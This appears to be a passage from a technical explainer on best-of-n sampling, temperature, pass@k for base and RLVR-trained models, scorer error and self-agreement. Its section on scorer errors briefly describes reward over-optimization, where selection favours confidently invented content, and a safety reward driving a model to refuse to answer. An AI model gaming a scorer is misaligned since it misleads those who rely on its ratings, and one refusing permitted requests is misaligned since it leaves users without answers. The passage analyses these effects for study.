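This mattered because the training used best-of-n. In each round, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned on the one with the highest score. At first they used only samples from the latest model, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

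Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, compared base and tuned models on 200 competition mathematics problems (MATH) and 100 programming problems (MBPP). For mathematics, they took the most common answer among 128 samples. For programming, they counted a problem as solved if any sample passed the unit tests, which is best-of-n with a perfect scorer. The table gives the temperatures at which accuracy was within two percentage points of the best.

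| Model | Task | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–1.3 |
| Llemma-7B, tuned on mathematics | MATH | 0.3–0.7 | 0.7–1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–1.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | MBPP | 0.7–0.9 | 0.9–1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | MBPP | 0.7–0.9 | 1.1–1.3 |

Models tuned for the task worked well at higher temperatures than other models, while general instruction tuning made little difference on mathematics. Du and colleagues recommend temperatures of 0.9 to 1.1 for task-tuned models and 0.5 to 0.7 for general ones. The results don't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, because several of the tuned models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The mathematics tests also used top-k sampling with k = 20, which removes most unsuitable tokens and probably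 explains why some models still worked at a temperature of 1.5.

Du and colleagues also propose a way to choose the temperature without labelled answers. As the temperature rises, a model's average token entropy increases slowly at first, then sharply. When they made a model follow its own greedy output at the same high temperatures, entropy stayed low. The sharp increase therefore comes mostly from bad tokens that enter the context and make further bad tokens more likely. Their method picks the temperature where the logarithm of entropy starts to curve upward, and adds 0.1 for best-of-n because one good sample is enough. On average, this scored 0.4 points below the best temperature for each model, while the best single temperature for all models scored 1.15 points below.

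Temperatures can also be mixed within one set of samples, but it's easy to overdo this. Suppose one problem is best solved at a low temperature and another at a high one, with a 4% success rate per sample at the right temperature and almost none at the wrong one. A temperature in between gives 2.5% on both. With 50 samples, the intermediate temperature solves each problem 72% of the time, while splitting the samples evenly between the two extremes solves each only 64% of the time. Orly and colleagues show that an even split generally helps only when the success rate at the specialized temperature is more than twice the rate at the intermediate one. They also show that the choice of temperature matters most for problems that take about as many attempts as the sample budget allows, since much easier problems get solved anyway and much harder ones remain unsolved.

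### Base and trained models at large k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, which is the accuracy best-of-n would reach with a perfect scorer when n = k. A model with lower average accuracy can therefore outperform one with a higher average if selection is good enough. Most of the evidence on this concerns RLVR and doesn't show what RLHF or DPO would do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with RLVR versions, sampling both at T = 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The RLVR models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts per problem.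 RLVR made the model solve many problems more reliably, but also increased the number it never solved.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had found no fundamentally new reasoning.

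They then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy alone did not explain the lost solutions. Adding a small KL penalty during training made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, presumably because R1's outputs included solutions that the base model would not have found.

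If RLVR mainly sharpens, a decoder might be able to do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled whole responses from a base model in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power. This is the whole-response version of a temperature of 0.25, which an ordinary decoder can't produce. Their method approximates it by trial and error:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
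2. The program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, and usually keeps the likelier one.
4. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block.

The method uses no reward or answer checker, but generates nearly nine times as many tokens. These are the single-answer scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

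| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Ordinary low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-response sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, sampling the base model at an ordinary low temperature achieves two-thirds of RLVR's gain, and whole-response sharpening achieves 87%. Comparing RLVR with a base model at T = 1 can therefore greatly overstate how much RLVR taught the model. Whole-response sharpening also matched the base model's pass@k at large k, while the RLVR model fell behind, so RLVR must have done more than lower the whole-response temperature.

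The sampling method's largest reported win over RLVR is less convincing, because it may be due more to a poor RLVR training run than to the method itself. The win came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, an already tuned model, on which RLVR barely improved mathematics and made programming worse.

Newer work finds that RLVR can also add abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gains were hidden by a fall in the total.

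They blame training that continues on problems the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts is almost certain to be solved in 256, so further practice can't raise its pass@256 but still sharpens the distribution. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore concentrated training on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts:

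| | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard RLVR (GRPO) | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Concentrated on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time. The results support the claim that the loss at large k is avoidable more strongly than the claim that the new solutions were previously impossible.

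Tasks that the base model almost never solves give a clearer test. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model solved none of the longer mazes in 512 attempts, while the version trained with RLVR solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training a model with RLVR in stages raised its pass rate to 100% on a family of artificial programming puzzles.

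The two sides may partly be describing the same change at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, which lets it build solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. If the base model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves it 35% of the time. Training only improved steps the model could already do, but the full solution would have been unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples from the base model.

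*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds to the evidence for sharpening. It finds that RLVR improved arithmetic reasoning by changing the output distribution, with no comparable change in how the model internally represents its errors. A reasonable reading is that RLVR mostly sharpens on problems within the base model's reach and can extend that reach when training targets harder ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current consensus similarly.

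A base model's lead at large k is of little use for oversight without a reliable scorer. Suppose 2% of its samples are correct, and the scorer accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Only 28% of the accepted answers would be correct. Unit tests and proof checkers can be much more accurate than this, but most of the requests that preference tuning targets have no comparable check.

### Errors in the scorer

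A learned scorer measures quality with some error, so selection favours responses that the scorer overrates. Suppose true quality and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Picking the best-scoring of 16 responses then raises true quality by 1.58 on average. If sharpening halves the spread of quality but not of the errors, noise makes up a larger share of the variation in scores, and the gain drops by 60%, to 0.62.

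With errors like these, more samples still help a little. The true quality of the selected response starts to fall with more samples when the scorer greatly overrates a few responses. Suppose one response in 500 has a true quality of −2 but always gets the top score because it contains, for example, a confident but invented citation. The other responses have a mean true quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly.

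| n | Chance that the bad response wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3% | 1.65 |
| 50 | 10% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 86% | −1.29 |

Over-optimization occurs when selecting harder for a scorer's ratings makes the outputs worse, even as the ratings keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and weaker proxy models as scorers. Best-of-n reached both the gains and the losses at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did. Larger language models gained less from selection, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as wide as for smaller models.

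Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of preference data. They trained proxy scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Their formula, which also covers best-of-n, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It could help a developer judge how far to trust a scorer before drawing more samples, if the gold model is a good substitute for people.

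A scorer can also accurately measure the wrong quality. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a model maximizing a safety reward tends to avoid answering. A safeguard that picks the safest of 16 responses has the same weakness and will return a refusal whenever the set contains one. Setting a minimum safety score, then choosing the most helpful response above it, would avoid this.

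Higher temperatures make responses harder to score correctly because they produce text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. In the example above, if a higher temperature made the bad response five times as common and changed nothing else, average quality at n = 50 would fall from 1.84 to 0.57. Du and colleagues could raise the temperature with little risk from the scorer because unit tests reject broken code, whereas a reward model might give strange text a high score.

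The Llama 2 result needs the same caution because temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest reward-model scores, not necessarily the best responses. Touvron and colleagues collected new preference data as the model changed and checked progress against a second, more general reward model. They saw no divergence between the two reward models, but they were checking the trained models, not the temperature curves. A developer who raises the temperature for best-of-n should have people rate some of the selected responses at the new setting.

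### When agreement is evidence

Instead of scoring responses, a system can take the most common answer or trust an answer only when all the samples agree. How much agreement is worth depends on how often the model also agrees with itself when it is wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and all ten samples agree at these rates:

| | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Accuracy when all ten agree |
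|---|---|---|---|
| Broad model | 60% | 5% | 97% |
| Sharpened model | 95% | 80% | 73% |

When all ten of the sharpened model's samples give the same answer, that answer is hardly more reliable than its answers in general. The samples come from the same weights and the same prompt, so they don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. At a temperature of zero, agreement is no evidence of correctness, because the decoder repeats the same answer whether it is right or wrong.

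Agreement among samples is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the samples reach it by different routes. Separate mistakes on a mathematics problem seldom lead to the same number. But if ten solutions all start with the same substitution, they are closer to one solution copied ten times. Agreement is even weaker evidence on questions with a popular wrong answer, such as those in TruthfulQA.

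Asking a second model helps less than one might expect, because different models can give very similar answers to open-ended requests. A calculation, a document or a test that doesn't depend on any model's opinion is better evidence. Where none is available, a developer can take questions with known answers, sample several responses to each at the deployed settings, and compare accuracy on the questions where all responses agree with accuracy overall. If the two are close, the system should not treat agreement as a reason to skip review.
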